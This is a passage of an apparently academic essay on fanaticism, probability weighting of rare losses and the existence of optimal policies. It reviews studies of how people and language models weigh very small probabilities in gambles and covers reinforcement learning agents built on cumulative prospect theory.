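Fanaticism has problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas use it to build a variant of the St. Petersburg game in which the nth prize is so large that a 1/2^n chance of it is better than the previous prize for certain. The game is then better than any of its possible outcomes, so a fanatic who has just played it would always swap the winnings for a new ticket. A fanatic also prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff.

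Others doubt that the arguments settle the matter. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) finds that the general principles behind two of the main arguments also conflict with fanaticism, and that every consistent view is strange. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some of the arguments count only against the less plausible alternatives to fanaticism, while others raise problems that fanaticism also faces. Tarsney (2026) holds that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite.

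### Fanatical about losses, but not about gains

Fanaticism about losses means that an agent would accept any sure loss, however great, to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough one. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against people who reject fanaticism about losses. Additional years of suffering, for example, do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

None of these philosophers tested their views against the near-zero condition. The results below are unpublished derivations from the theorem of Rásonyi and Rodrigues and its proof.

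For an agent with continuous weighting functions, fanaticism about gains requires that u+ be unbounded and that w+(p) be positive for every positive p. Fanaticism about losses requires the same of u− and w−. Bounding gains rules out the first kind of fanaticism but has no effect on the second. With finitely many trading dates, bounded gains and some independent randomness, the two requirements on u− and w− also guarantee an optimal policy. Continuous trading requires more, because a loss of only 1/p must already be bad enough.

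So an investor has an optimal policy in the continuous-time market only if they are fanatical about losses, which rules out anyone who would value a reversed St. Petersburg game sensibly. In this game, the player loses $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, and so on. With u−(x) = x^0.88 and no weighting, the game is as bad as a sure loss of $16. With the weights p^0.69, its disutility is infinite, and the investor would pay any sum to escape it, although every possible loss is finite.

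### Ignoring everything below a cut-off

Threshold discounting, the rule that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, goes back at least to 1714, when Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a letter. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends the rule because people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor and close to death. Monton also points out that we live only once, and too briefly for long shots to average out. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, where so many people make decisions that some of their long shots will succeed.

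The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued for a similar rule in 2014. He reasoned that nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, so a rule of choice must tolerate small errors, including treating a tiny probability as zero. Wilkinson objects that the cut-off would need the same tolerance. If we may ignore a probability of ε, we may also ignore 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually any probability. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues more modestly that our evidence is often too coarse to support a definite probability for a very unlikely outcome, and that this sometimes justifies rounding the probability down to zero.

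Under the simple rule, an agent that describes its future in enough detail would ignore the prospect of ten more years of happy life, because those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cut-off. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem with tail discounting, which uses cumulative probabilities. The agent ignores the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to a small total probability on each side, except to break ties.

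Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that neglecting small probabilities conflicts with dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is never worse and sometimes better. Suppose two jobs differ only in that one carries a one-in-a-billion risk of death. An agent that treats this risk as zero is indifferent between them, and would prefer the dangerous job if it paid one cent more. If the agent used the ignored outcomes to break ties, it would choose the safer job at equal pay but still prefer the dangerous one for an extra cent.

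In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) shows that other people can exploit an agent that discounts small probabilities. One reason is that such an agent violates Independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which of them is better. Suppose the agent ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 and otherwise minimises its expected loss. It owns a house worth $100,000. The summer has a 1-in-20 chance of being dry. If it is dry, the house has a 1-in-100 chance of burning down, and otherwise there is no risk. In a dry summer, the agent will pay $900 for insurance, since the expected loss is $1,000. In spring, however, the chance of a fire is only 1 in 2,000, so the agent ignores it and considers only the 1-in-20 chance of spending $900 on insurance, an expected cost of $45. It would therefore pay $40 to make itself unable to buy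 the insurance. Whatever happens, this leaves it $40 poorer than if it had kept its money and not bought insurance.

A cut-off fails the near-zero condition because w−(p)·u−(1/p) is exactly zero for every p below the cut-off. The failure doesn't depend on continuous trading either. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 10,000, and somebody offers a bet that loses $1 million with probability 1 in 20,000 and otherwise wins $1. The bet has an expected loss of about $49, but the agent treats it as a certain gain of $1. If u+(x) = 1 − e^(−x), one unit of the bet is worth 0.63 to the agent and ten units are worth 0.99995, although ten units could lose it $10 million. Adding another unit is always strictly better, so no number of units is best and the tie-breaking rule never applies.

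A variable cut-off avoids this result. Wilkinson reports that Smith prefers a version that sets the cut-off for an option with finitely many outcomes below the probability of its least likely outcome. An agent using this version ignores nothing in the bet above, and with u−(x) = x^0.88 it refuses the bet. But it also ignores nothing in the insurance scheme, where each policy has only two outcomes. In the continuous-time market it therefore behaves like an investor without probability weighting, and with that disutility it has no optimal policy. It can also be a fanatic, since it counts every small chance of a single prize.

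### A ceiling and a floor on utility

Capping both the utility of gains and the disutility of losses would prevent fanaticism in both directions while leaving expected utility theory intact. Many economists and decision theorists favour this solution. An agent that maximises expected utility satisfies Independence, so it avoids the money pumps that threaten agents who discount tiny probabilities.

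Beckstead and Thomas object that if the total value of all lives has an upper limit, what we should do here depends on what happened in remote places. If a great many good lives existed in distant galaxies long ago, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty could be almost worthless. They also describe a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that earlier generations conspired to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, total value is already near the limit and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing, whereas a benefit to a few people may add more if the past was terrible. Bounded value may therefore favour an action that helps a few people only in the unlikely event that the conspiracy theory is true, which is the kind of long shot that the limit was supposed to prevent.

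This objection is strongest when utility measures the value of the whole world. An investor's utility can depend on its own gains and losses alone, and events in another galaxy don't bring those closer to a limit. Beckstead and Thomas accept that some goods may be impossible to realise far away, but they still find it strange for a choice to depend so heavily on payoffs it cannot affect.

A limit on the disutility of losses creates a more direct problem, because it can make an agent risk an enormous loss to avoid a much smaller one. Suppose u−(x) = 1000x/(1000 + x), which never exceeds 1,000. A sure loss of $2,000 has a disutility of 667, and a 50% chance of losing a trillion dollars has a disutility of just under 500, so the agent would choose the gamble. Like every agent whose disutility from losses is bounded, it also fails the near-zero condition under any continuous weighting function.

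### Buchak's risk function

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends probability weighting as a rational attitude and not just as a description of behaviour. In ordinary expected utility theory, risk aversion comes from a concave utility function. Buchak argues that utility should measure only how good each outcome is, and that a separate risk function r should capture how much the agent cares about the worst and best that could happen. The value of an option is

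Σ [r(P≥x) − r(P>x)] · u(x)

where P≥x is the probability of an outcome at least as good as x, and P>x is the probability of a strictly better one. The function r increases from 0 to 1. With r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an outcome with utility 1, and otherwise 0, is worth 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the agent is cautious even though its utility function is not concave.

Buchak's theory does not by itself prevent fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas note that a chance p of an outcome with utility u(y) is worth r(p)·u(y), which has no upper limit if u has none. Buchak mentions, without endorsing the idea, that r could give extreme outcomes zero weight, but this is another form of cut-off.

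It is tempting to compare r near zero directly with w− near zero, but r accumulates probability from the best outcome downwards. A worst outcome with probability p has the weight 1 − r(1 − p). The theory is therefore a special case of cumulative prospect theory with a fixed reference point, in which

w+(p) = r(p) and w−(p) = 1 − r(1 − p)

The weight on rare gains depends on r near zero, and the weight on rare losses depends on r near one. With r(p) = p², the loss weight is 2p − p², so a one-in-a-million loss counts about twice as much as it would without weighting. This cautious agent still sells insurance without limit if u−(x) = x^0.88, because the product w−(p)·u−(1/p) is then about 2·p^0.12, which falls to zero as p does. The same is true of every risk function with a finite slope at one, provided that disutility grows more slowly than the loss.

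Other risk functions in Buchak's theory pass. If r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^0.69, the slope of r at p = 1 is infinite, and a loss with probability p gets a weight of exactly p^0.69. Because r is convex, the agent is risk averse in Buchak's sense. It also gives a small chance of a gain less weight than its probability. An agent can therefore overweight rare losses without overweighting unlikely gains.

### The average of the worst outcomes

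At the 5% level, conditional value at risk (also called expected shortfall) is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, weighted by probability. Risk managers use it as an alternative to value at risk. Its main drawback as a complete rule for choice is that the other 95% of outcomes don't affect it. An agent can reduce this problem by averaging the measure with the ordinary expectation.

An agent that maximises the average utility of its worst 5% of outcomes has the loss weight 20p for p up to 0.05, and 1 after that. It multiplies the probability of a rare loss by twenty, however rare the loss is. The near-zero condition therefore fails whenever u− grows more slowly than the loss, even though the agent looks very cautious.

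The failure is easy to miss in a test that stops at moderate probabilities. In the lognormal market, suppose an investor with u−(x) = x^0.88 raises $5 by selling insurance against a 90% fall in the stock. The weighted disutility is 3.9 and the policy is worth −3.0, so not trading is much better. Raising $50 by insuring against a 99% fall is worth −0.4, so not trading is still better. But raising $500 by insuring against a 99.9% fall has a weighted disutility of only 0.25, and the policy is worth 0.75. Continuing this way with rarer crashes brings the value as close to 1 as the investor likes.

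Changing the level of the average changes the point at which the scheme becomes attractive, but there is still such a point. At the 0.1% level the factor is 1,000 instead of 20, but 1,000·p^0.12 still approaches zero as p does. Mixing in the ordinary expectation makes the factor smaller. Even linear disutility, u−(x) = x, is only the borderline case, where the product settles at 20 and there is still no optimal policy.

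### A weight that jumps at zero

A weighting function can also jump at zero, giving no weight to an impossible gain but at least a fixed minimum to any possible one, however improbable. For example, if w+(0) = 0 and w+(p) = 0.05 + 0.95p for every positive p, the agent gives any possible gain at least 5% of the total weight. Dierkes and Sejdiu recommend a discontinuous function of this kind.

For gains, the jump can remove the optimum from a very simple choice. An agent may buy any chance p of a prize worth one unit of utility, and pays p units for it. The value of the ticket is

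0.05 + 0.95p − p = 0.05 − 0.05p

A 1% chance is worth 0.0495, and a one-in-a-million chance is worth almost exactly 0.05. A smaller positive chance is always better, but a chance of zero is worth nothing, so there is no best ticket. This is true even though gains are bounded, the agent chooses only once, and the available probabilities form a closed interval. Under the continuous function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains, the same agent does have a best ticket, with a chance of about 8.5%.

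For losses, the jump has the opposite effect. Suppose gains are bounded by M = 1, w+ is continuous, w−(p) = 0.05 + 0.95p for every positive p, and u−(x) = x^0.88. Any policy that could lose more than $30 has a weighted disutility above 1, however unlikely the loss. An investor with no capital can always get zero by not trading, and so rejects every such policy. The jump puts the same floor on wealth under all the remaining policies, so an optimal policy exists even though w− is not continuous.

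The drawback is that this investor is extremely cautious and would refuse a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing $31, however large the gain offered in return. Since almost everything we do carries some tiny risk of a serious loss, an agent like this could hardly act unless it treated most such risks as impossible, which would bring back a cut-off.

The table compares the approaches in the lognormal market with gains bounded by 1. A loss of x has disutility x^0.88, except in the row with two ceilings, where disutility never exceeds 1 and the agent does not weight probabilities.

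| Approach | Weight of a one-in-a-million loss | Product at one in a million | Product at one in a trillion | Optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Ceilings on gains and losses | 0.000001 | At most 0.000001 | At most 10^(−12) | No |
| Buchak, r(p) = p² | 0.000002 | 0.38 | 0.073 | No |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.00002 | 3.8 | 0.73 | No |
| Buchak, r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^0.69 | 0.000072 | 14 | 190 | Yes |
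| Jump to 0.05, for losses only | 0.05 | 9,500 | 1.8 billion | Yes |

At a probability of one in a million, the weights given by the average of the worst 5% and by Buchak's second function differ by less than a factor of four. The outcome depends on whether the product rises or falls as the loss becomes rarer.

### Can it be rational to overweight rare losses?

Probability weighting may describe people accurately without being rational. The main argument against its rationality is the money pump, which Gustafsson (2022) describes in *Money-Pump Arguments* as a situation in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices it would face. Much of what Kosonen says about the Independence axiom applies to any theory that violates it, including cumulative prospect theory and Buchak's theory.

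Agents that meet the near-zero condition are also vulnerable. One example is an agent with the loss weights p^0.69 and a disutility of one per dollar lost. It has a 50% chance of losing $1,000. If it avoids that loss, it will face a 10% risk of losing $100, which it can then insure against for $15. At that point the 10% risk has a weight of 0.204, so the agent would pay up to $20 for the insurance and buys it. Beforehand, however, the $1,000 loss is still the worst possible outcome and has 62% of the total weight. Planning to insure then adds 5.7 to the agent's disutility, while planning not to insure adds only 4.2. The agent would therefore pay $1 in advance to have the offer withdrawn, which leaves it $1 poorer in every case than if it had kept the dollar and declined the insurance.

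One reply is that an agent can adopt a plan at the start and stick to it. The investor in Rásonyi and Rodrigues's theorem needs to do this anyway, because a policy that is optimal at the start may no longer look optimal when the investor later applies the probability weights to the remaining risks. Critics answer that a past decision gives an agent no reason to act against its present preferences.

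Overweighting rare losses can keep an investor from accepting ever larger catastrophes, but an investor with disutility x^1.1 also avoids this trap, without distorting probabilities or violating Independence. The near-zero condition can therefore justify extra concern about rare losses, but not the choice to put that concern in the probability weights rather than the disutility.

Whether an agent can choose a steeper disutility depends on what utility means. In standard expected utility theory, a utility function only has to represent the agent's preferences, so it can be as steep as those preferences require. If utility instead measures how bad outcomes really are, as Buchak believes, we cannot adjust it to obtain better behaviour. Someone who thinks two million years of suffering are exactly twice as bad as one million has linear disutility. With bounded gains and undistorted probabilities,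 this person is in the borderline case and has no optimal policy in the continuous-time market. Within the theory, only some form of overweighting can give them one.

Some apparent overweighting may also be a correct response to doubt about the probabilities. Suppose a model puts the chance of a loss at one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model is wrong, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of the loss if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million. An agent that acts on this figure seems to multiply a tiny probability by a thousand, but it has not distorted the probability and cannot be money-pumped for using it.

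If this doubt kept the chance of every possible loss above one in a million, it would work like a jump in w−. With M = 1 and u−(x) = x^0.88, an investor with no capital would then reject any policy that could lose more than about $6.6 million. This safeguard disappears if the agent is more confident that a loss will not happen the larger the loss is. A model that is wrong about a 99% crash may well be wrong about a 99.99% crash too. But the larger crash is still less likely, and the conclusion for the investor depends on how much less likely it is.

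## How people and language models weigh very small probabilities

The near-zero condition can be restated as a question about insurance. An agent with a probability p of losing 1/p dollars has an expected loss of one dollar. Let c be the most it would pay to be rid of this risk. A sure loss of c is then exactly as bad as the risk, so

u−(c) = w−(p) · u−(1/p)

Since u− is continuous and rises from zero, the right-hand side stays above some positive number exactly when c does. The condition therefore requires the agent to keep paying at least some fixed amount, perhaps ten cents, per dollar of expected loss, however rare and large the loss becomes. This is easier to test because an experimenter need not separate the weights from the disutility, but would have to ask about every probability down to zero.

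### How researchers estimate weighting functions

Most estimates start from certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people value the same as a gamble. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) reanalyses pricing data from 75 people, who chose between a two-outcome gamble and a series of sure amounts. Each choice determined the next sure amount, until the amounts converged on the certainty equivalent.

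Researchers calculate a decision weight from an answer by dividing the disutility of the sure loss by the disutility of the possible loss. If a 5% chance of losing $100 is as bad as a sure loss of $8, the weight is 0.108 when disutility is x^0.88, but only 0.08 when disutility is linear. Researchers don't know the disutility function in advance, so they choose formulas for the disutility and weighting functions and fit the parameters to all of a person's answers together. The resulting weights depend partly on the formulas chosen.

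Inconsistent answers can also look like probability weighting. *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents* (Wilcox, 2016) showed that people whose utility function varies randomly from one choice to the next can produce average certainty equivalents with this pattern, even though they never distort a probability. Suppose a person has utility x^0.5 half of the time and x^1.5 the other half. Their average certainty equivalent is $2.33 for a 1% chance of $100 and $87 for a 90% chance, so they seem to overweight the small probability and underweight the large one. As the probability p falls further, the average approaches 50·p^(2/3), which a researcher could easily mistake for strong overweighting of rare events.

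### Two functions that agree above 1%

Even perfectly consistent answers would not show how the weighting function behaves as the probability approaches zero. For example, the Tversky–Kahneman function for losses with γ = 0.69 can be changed below 1% so that it falls in a straight line from 0.0397 at 1% to zero at 0%. No experiment with probabilities of 1% or more can distinguish the changed function from the original, but with disutility x^0.88, only the original satisfies the near-zero condition. The table shows the most that an agent with each function would pay to insure against a loss with an expected value of $1.

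| Probability of the loss | Size of the loss | Tversky–Kahneman function | Straight line below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $2.56 | $2.56 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $4.39 | $1.87 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $7.29 | $1.36 |
| 1 in a million | $1 million | $20 | $0.73 |
| 1 in a trillion | $1 trillion | $390 | $0.11 |

The second agent pays more than the expected loss at every probability in the table down to 1 in 10,000, so it would look like a cautious buyer of insurance in almost any study. But in the lognormal market, selling insurance against stock falls of 90%, 99% and 99.9% is worth 0.21, 0.72 and 0.95 to it, and the values keep rising towards the ceiling of 1 as the insured fall gets larger. For the first agent, selling any of this insurance is worse than not trading.

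A smooth function could bend the same way, so the corner at 1% is not essential. An experiment at 1 in 1,000 would easily tell these two agents apart, but a third function could follow the Tversky–Kahneman curve down to 1 in 1,000 and become a straight line there. Testing lower probabilities only lowers the point at which the functions can diverge. It also soon becomes impractical, because a one-in-a-million risk with an expected loss of $1 requires a possible loss of $1 million, and no experimenter can make a participant pay that.

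### Rare disasters: ignored or overweighted

Psychologists doubted from the beginning that a smooth curve describes behaviour at probabilities near zero. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) wrote that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted", and they left their weighting function undefined close to zero and one. They did pose a hypothetical choice involving one fairly small probability, and 83% of 72 respondents preferred a sure loss of 5 Israeli pounds to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. These people would pay at least the full expected loss for insurance, as the condition requires at that probability.

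In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), participants bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some participants bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of four cents. A second experiment kept the probability at 1% and raised the loss to $40. Participants again split into these two groups, and 50 rounds of experience did not bring the groups together.

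A weighting function never decreases as the probability rises, so if someone would truly pay nothing to avoid a 1% chance of losing $40, then w−(0.01) is zero, and so is the weight of every smaller probability. A single case of such complete neglect would be enough to show that the near-zero condition fails, whereas no number of high bids could show that it holds. But it is doubtful that the participants who bid nothing neglect the risk completely, since someone might think an expected loss of 40 cents is not worth the trouble and still pay to avoid a 1% chance of losing a house.

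Other laboratory studies of insurance decisions point towards neglect. *Preference for insuring against probable small losses* reports that people prefer insuring against likely small losses to insuring against unlikely large ones, and offers two explanations. One is that each additional dollar lost matters less than the one before. The other is that people refuse to protect themselves against losses whose probability is below some threshold. Both work against the near-zero condition, the first by slowing the growth of u− and the second by setting w− to zero below that threshold.

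Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, propose an explanation that needs no unusual preferences. In their model, people maximise expected utility, but finding out the true probability of a disaster takes time or money. If the risk seems too small to justify the effort, they don't look into it and don't buy insurance, even at a favourable price. The threshold comes from the difficulty of learning the probability, so an insurer or regulator who supplied it could remove the threshold.

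According to *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020), people tend to prepare too little for rare catastrophes, and presenting the risk over a longer period may lead more of them to buy flood insurance. A 1% chance of a flood each year, for example, is a 26% chance of at least one flood in thirty years. The 1992 functions predict that the longer period would instead reduce what people will pay per year. An agent with those functions would pay up to 2.6% of the possible loss for one year's cover. If it considered the thirty years together and counted only one flood, it would pay about 26% of the loss in total, or less than 0.9% a year. If the longer period makes people more willing to insure, they were probably giving the annual risk too little weight.

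### Learning the odds from experience

Participants in the experiments above read the probabilities. People more often learn about a risk from experience, and they then behave differently. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave some participants written descriptions of gambles and let others sample the outcomes by pressing two buttons on a screen. One choice was between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) describes systematic differences of this kind across more than a decade of research.

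One cause is that small samples often miss rare events. Hertwig's participants typically pressed each button about seven times, and seven draws miss a 10% event 48% of the time. A sample of 100 draws misses a 1-in-1,000 event with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%. In the other 10% of samples, the event appears at least once, so it seems at least ten times as common as it is. The average frequency across all samples is correct, but almost nobody sees that average. A person would need about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing the event even once.

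People may overweight every frequency they observe and still, on average, fail the near-zero condition if disutility grows more slowly than the loss. Suppose that many people each observe 100 draws and apply the Tversky–Kahneman loss function to the frequency they see. When p is very small, a fraction 100p of them see the event once and give it a weight of 0.0397, and nearly all the others give it zero. The average weight is 3.97p, the same straight line as in the table above. A larger sample makes the line steeper, but its slope at zero is finite for any fixed sample size.

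Missing rare events in a sample only partly explains why people underweight them. Klingebiel and Zhu separate the way people receive information from the information itself. Sampling leaves people unsure which option is better in expectation, which they could calculate if they had read the true odds. In two laboratory studies and a review of earlier work, Klingebiel and Zhu find that choices based on samples respond to how statistically confident people can be about which option is better. Underweighting may therefore be partly a reasonable response to limited evidence rather than a fixed feature of a person's preferences.

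### Language models and described gambles

Since 2025, researchers have asked language models many of the same questions. The studies in this part record what a model says it would choose when asked about a gamble, and its answer usually has no real consequence.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave seven models a series of paired lotteries that economists had developed for field experiments, in which the lowest probability was 10%. They fitted an exponent σ for utility, a loss-aversion factor λ, and the parameter γ of the Tversky–Kahneman weighting function. The fits for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B were too poor to be reliable by the paper's own criteria. Among the other models, γ ranged from 0.58 for Mistral-7B, which implies strong overweighting of small probabilities, to 3.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, which implies that it almost ignores them. The parameters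 also shifted when Wang and colleagues replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "very unlikely", although they had first measured the probability each model attached to each phrase.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles, each presented once as gains and once as losses. The lowest probability was again 10%. Each gamble came with either its odds or a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. Models trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff in both formats. The choices of conversational models depended much more on the order of the options, on whether the gamble involved gains or losses, and on whether it came with odds or outcomes.

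If these fits held all the way down to a probability of zero, and each agent had bounded utility for gains, the near-zero condition would hold exactly when γ is below σ. The table shows the results of this test.

| Who chose, and from what | Source | σ | γ | Product w−(p)·u−(1/p) as p falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, stated odds, main fit | Ge and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.79 | Grows without limit |
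| People, stated odds, alternative fit | Ge and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.13 | Falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-R1, stated odds | Ge and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.81 | Grows without limit |
| DeepSeek-R1, past outcomes | Ge and colleagues | 0.99 | 1.00 | Falls to zero |
| GPT-4.1, stated odds | Ge and colleagues | 0.79 | 2.17 | Falls to zero |
| GPT-4.1, past outcomes | Ge and colleagues | 1.53 | 0.74 | Grows without limit |
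| Gemini-2.5-Flash, stated odds | Ge and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.89 | Grows without limit |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, stated odds | Wang and colleagues | 0.495 | 0.814 | Falls to zero |

The answers depend on the presentation, the study and the fitting method. The first two rows describe the same choices by the same people. Ge and colleagues fitted them once with separate measures of decisiveness for gains and losses and once with a standard loss-aversion factor, and the two versions fit about equally well. The alternative fit is also flawed because its weighting function, at γ = 0.13, does not always increase with probability. It gives a 1-in-1,000 event more weight (0.029) than a 1-in-100 event (0.019).

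Models that make nearly the same choices can also receive very different parameters, because three pairs of gambles are too few to determine a whole curve. The open reasoning models in the study agreed almost perfectly on the gambles with stated odds, yet γ is 0.82 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.16 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. At a probability of one in a million, the first value implies a weight about twelve times the actual probability, and the second implies a weight about one ninth of it.

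Some studies are more detailed but have other limitations. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates separate weighting parameters for gains and losses, which the near-zero condition requires, but uses only four probabilities on each side. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) fits Prelec's function to reasoning models, and finds that prompts designed to induce fear lower the fitted exponent of utility, so the estimate depends on the mood the prompt sets.

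Prospect theory can fit a model's choices well without providing much evidence of probability weighting. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) found that prospect theory best described the choices of eight out of nine models. Every gamble had even odds, so the only weight that could affect a choice was w(0.5), and the shape of the weighting curve can't be inferred from the result. The good fit mainly reflects a tendency to take a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected value. Loss aversion was weak, with λ between 0.88 and 1.59, compared with 2.25 in the 1992 estimates.

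### Expected value, with exceptions

Newer models increasingly seem to calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered a series of OpenAI models a 50% chance of 20 tokens against various sure amounts. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5. The expected value is 10, but the sure amounts were whole numbers, so a risk-neutral model could score 9.5. The newer models were also more consistent. The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed across dozens of rewordings and format changes. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that calculation explains both trends, because it gives the same answer however the question is phrased.

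Claude Opus 5 was the main exception. Its certainty equivalent changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were shown together or one at a time, and it was strongly risk averse in six of the realistic scenarios. Several models also answered differently depending on who would benefit. Kimi K3, for example, valued the gamble at 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.8 when choosing for a human.

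An earlier study, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), found less agreement with expected value. It inferred preferences from the scores that twelve models assigned internally to the possible answers in a portfolio task. All twelve were risk averse, but their preferences changed with the prompt. Fine-tuning could give a model a chosen attitude to risk, so a measurement may describe the training of one version and not language models in general. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) used natural-language scenarios and also found that the risk appetite of five models depended on how the prompt described the situation.

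One experiment did test very small probabilities, though only for gains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. In a version that stops after 20 tosses, the largest prize is about $1 million, with a probability of about one in a million, and the game's expected value is $21. At each of two randomness settings, at least 25 of the 28 models bid $21. An agent that ignored every probability below 1 in 1,000 would bid roughly half as much, and one with the 1992 functions would bid about $330. The models therefore appear to have weighted even the rarest prizes by their actual probabilities.

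The same models didn't apply this rule to the unlimited game. Its expected value is infinite, but most bids were finite, with a median of $10 or $20 depending on the setting. People also usually bid low in the original game, and the models' low bids may reflect familiarity with a famous puzzle. When asked to imagine being human, the models left 86 of 140 bids unchanged, lowered 32 and raised 22.

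### When models act and see the results

A model that calculates correctly when asked about a gamble may behave differently over many rounds of play. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, let language models choose repeatedly and learn from the outcomes. Like people in such tasks, the models underweighted rare events, but for a different reason. They reacted strongly to the most recent outcomes. A rare loss is usually absent from the last few rounds, so an agent that attends mainly to those rounds will tend to behave as if the loss could not happen. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the case of an agent that learns about catastrophes from its own experience.

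Knowing the odds does not guarantee good decisions when gambling either. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), models placed bets that won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake. The average loss was ten cents per dollar, so an agent that maximised expected money would not have bet at all. The prompts included up to five additional pieces of text, two of which gave the payout and the chance of winning. Across four models, the bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5% with none of them to 59% with all five. Among prompts with the same number of pieces, those that gave both figures led to fewer bankruptcies, but models still often went bankrupt even with the information needed to calculate that they should stop.

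Models also differ in how they respond as an environment becomes more dangerous. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that greater danger generally reduced risk-taking. GPT-5.4 continued to take part but acted less aggressively, while Gemini barely changed its already cautious behaviour. These results do not identify a weighting function, because an agent can become more cautious by changing its probability weights, its disutility or its estimate of the danger.

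Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent, and they say that very unlikely, extreme outcomes still need study. At most, one can extrapolate a rule from the answers. If a model followed the rule of valuing every risk at its expected dollar loss, then w−(p) = p and u−(x) = x, and the product would equal 1 at every probability. With bounded gains, this is the borderline case, in which no optimal policy exists in the continuous-time market. But the models depart from this rule at large stakes. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of an even gamble from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk neutral to accepting about 8% less than the expected value, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from accepting 10% less to 24% less. The near-zero condition concerns losses that become larger and rarer together, so tests of large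 stakes at even odds and tests of rare gains can't show whether the product will rise or fall.

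## What the condition means for AI agents facing rare extremes

A language model's answers about lotteries reveal little about how it would act at the extremes, but a designer can build an agent explicitly to maximize CPT value. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Prashanth, Jie and colleagues combined the theory with reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error. As far as they knew, they were the first to do so. They argued that an agent serving people should value outcomes as those people do. In their main example, the agent controls traffic lights and the outcomes are travellers' delays.

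An ordinary learner maximises the expected total of its rewards. A CPT learner measures each possible total from a reference point and applies the investor's formula to the whole distribution of totals. The weights therefore apply to the results of complete runs, not to single steps.

### An optimum exists when everything is finite

*Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) studies this problem in a decision process with finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps and bounded rewards. The paper describes the properties of optimal policies "when they exist". An optimal policy always exists in this setting if the weighting functions and utilities are continuous.

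The earlier compactness argument applies, because a policy here is a finite list of probabilities, one for each action after each possible history, and the CPT value varies continuously with the list. The near-zero condition isn't needed, because no run can lose more than the worst reward times the number of steps.

A learning algorithm may still fail to find this policy. Lepel and Barakat's method keeps the probability of every action above zero, so it can only approach a policy that rules out some action. This is harmless, since the agent could carry out the limiting policy. A more serious problem is that the CPT value can have many local peaks. Lepel and Barakat prove that their algorithm converges to policies where the slope of the value is zero, which need not be the best.

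### Randomness and a running total

Lepel and Barakat show that a CPT learner may need to randomise because of its probability weights. The agent described earlier likewise preferred a 2% chance of taking a bet to either taking it or refusing it for certain.

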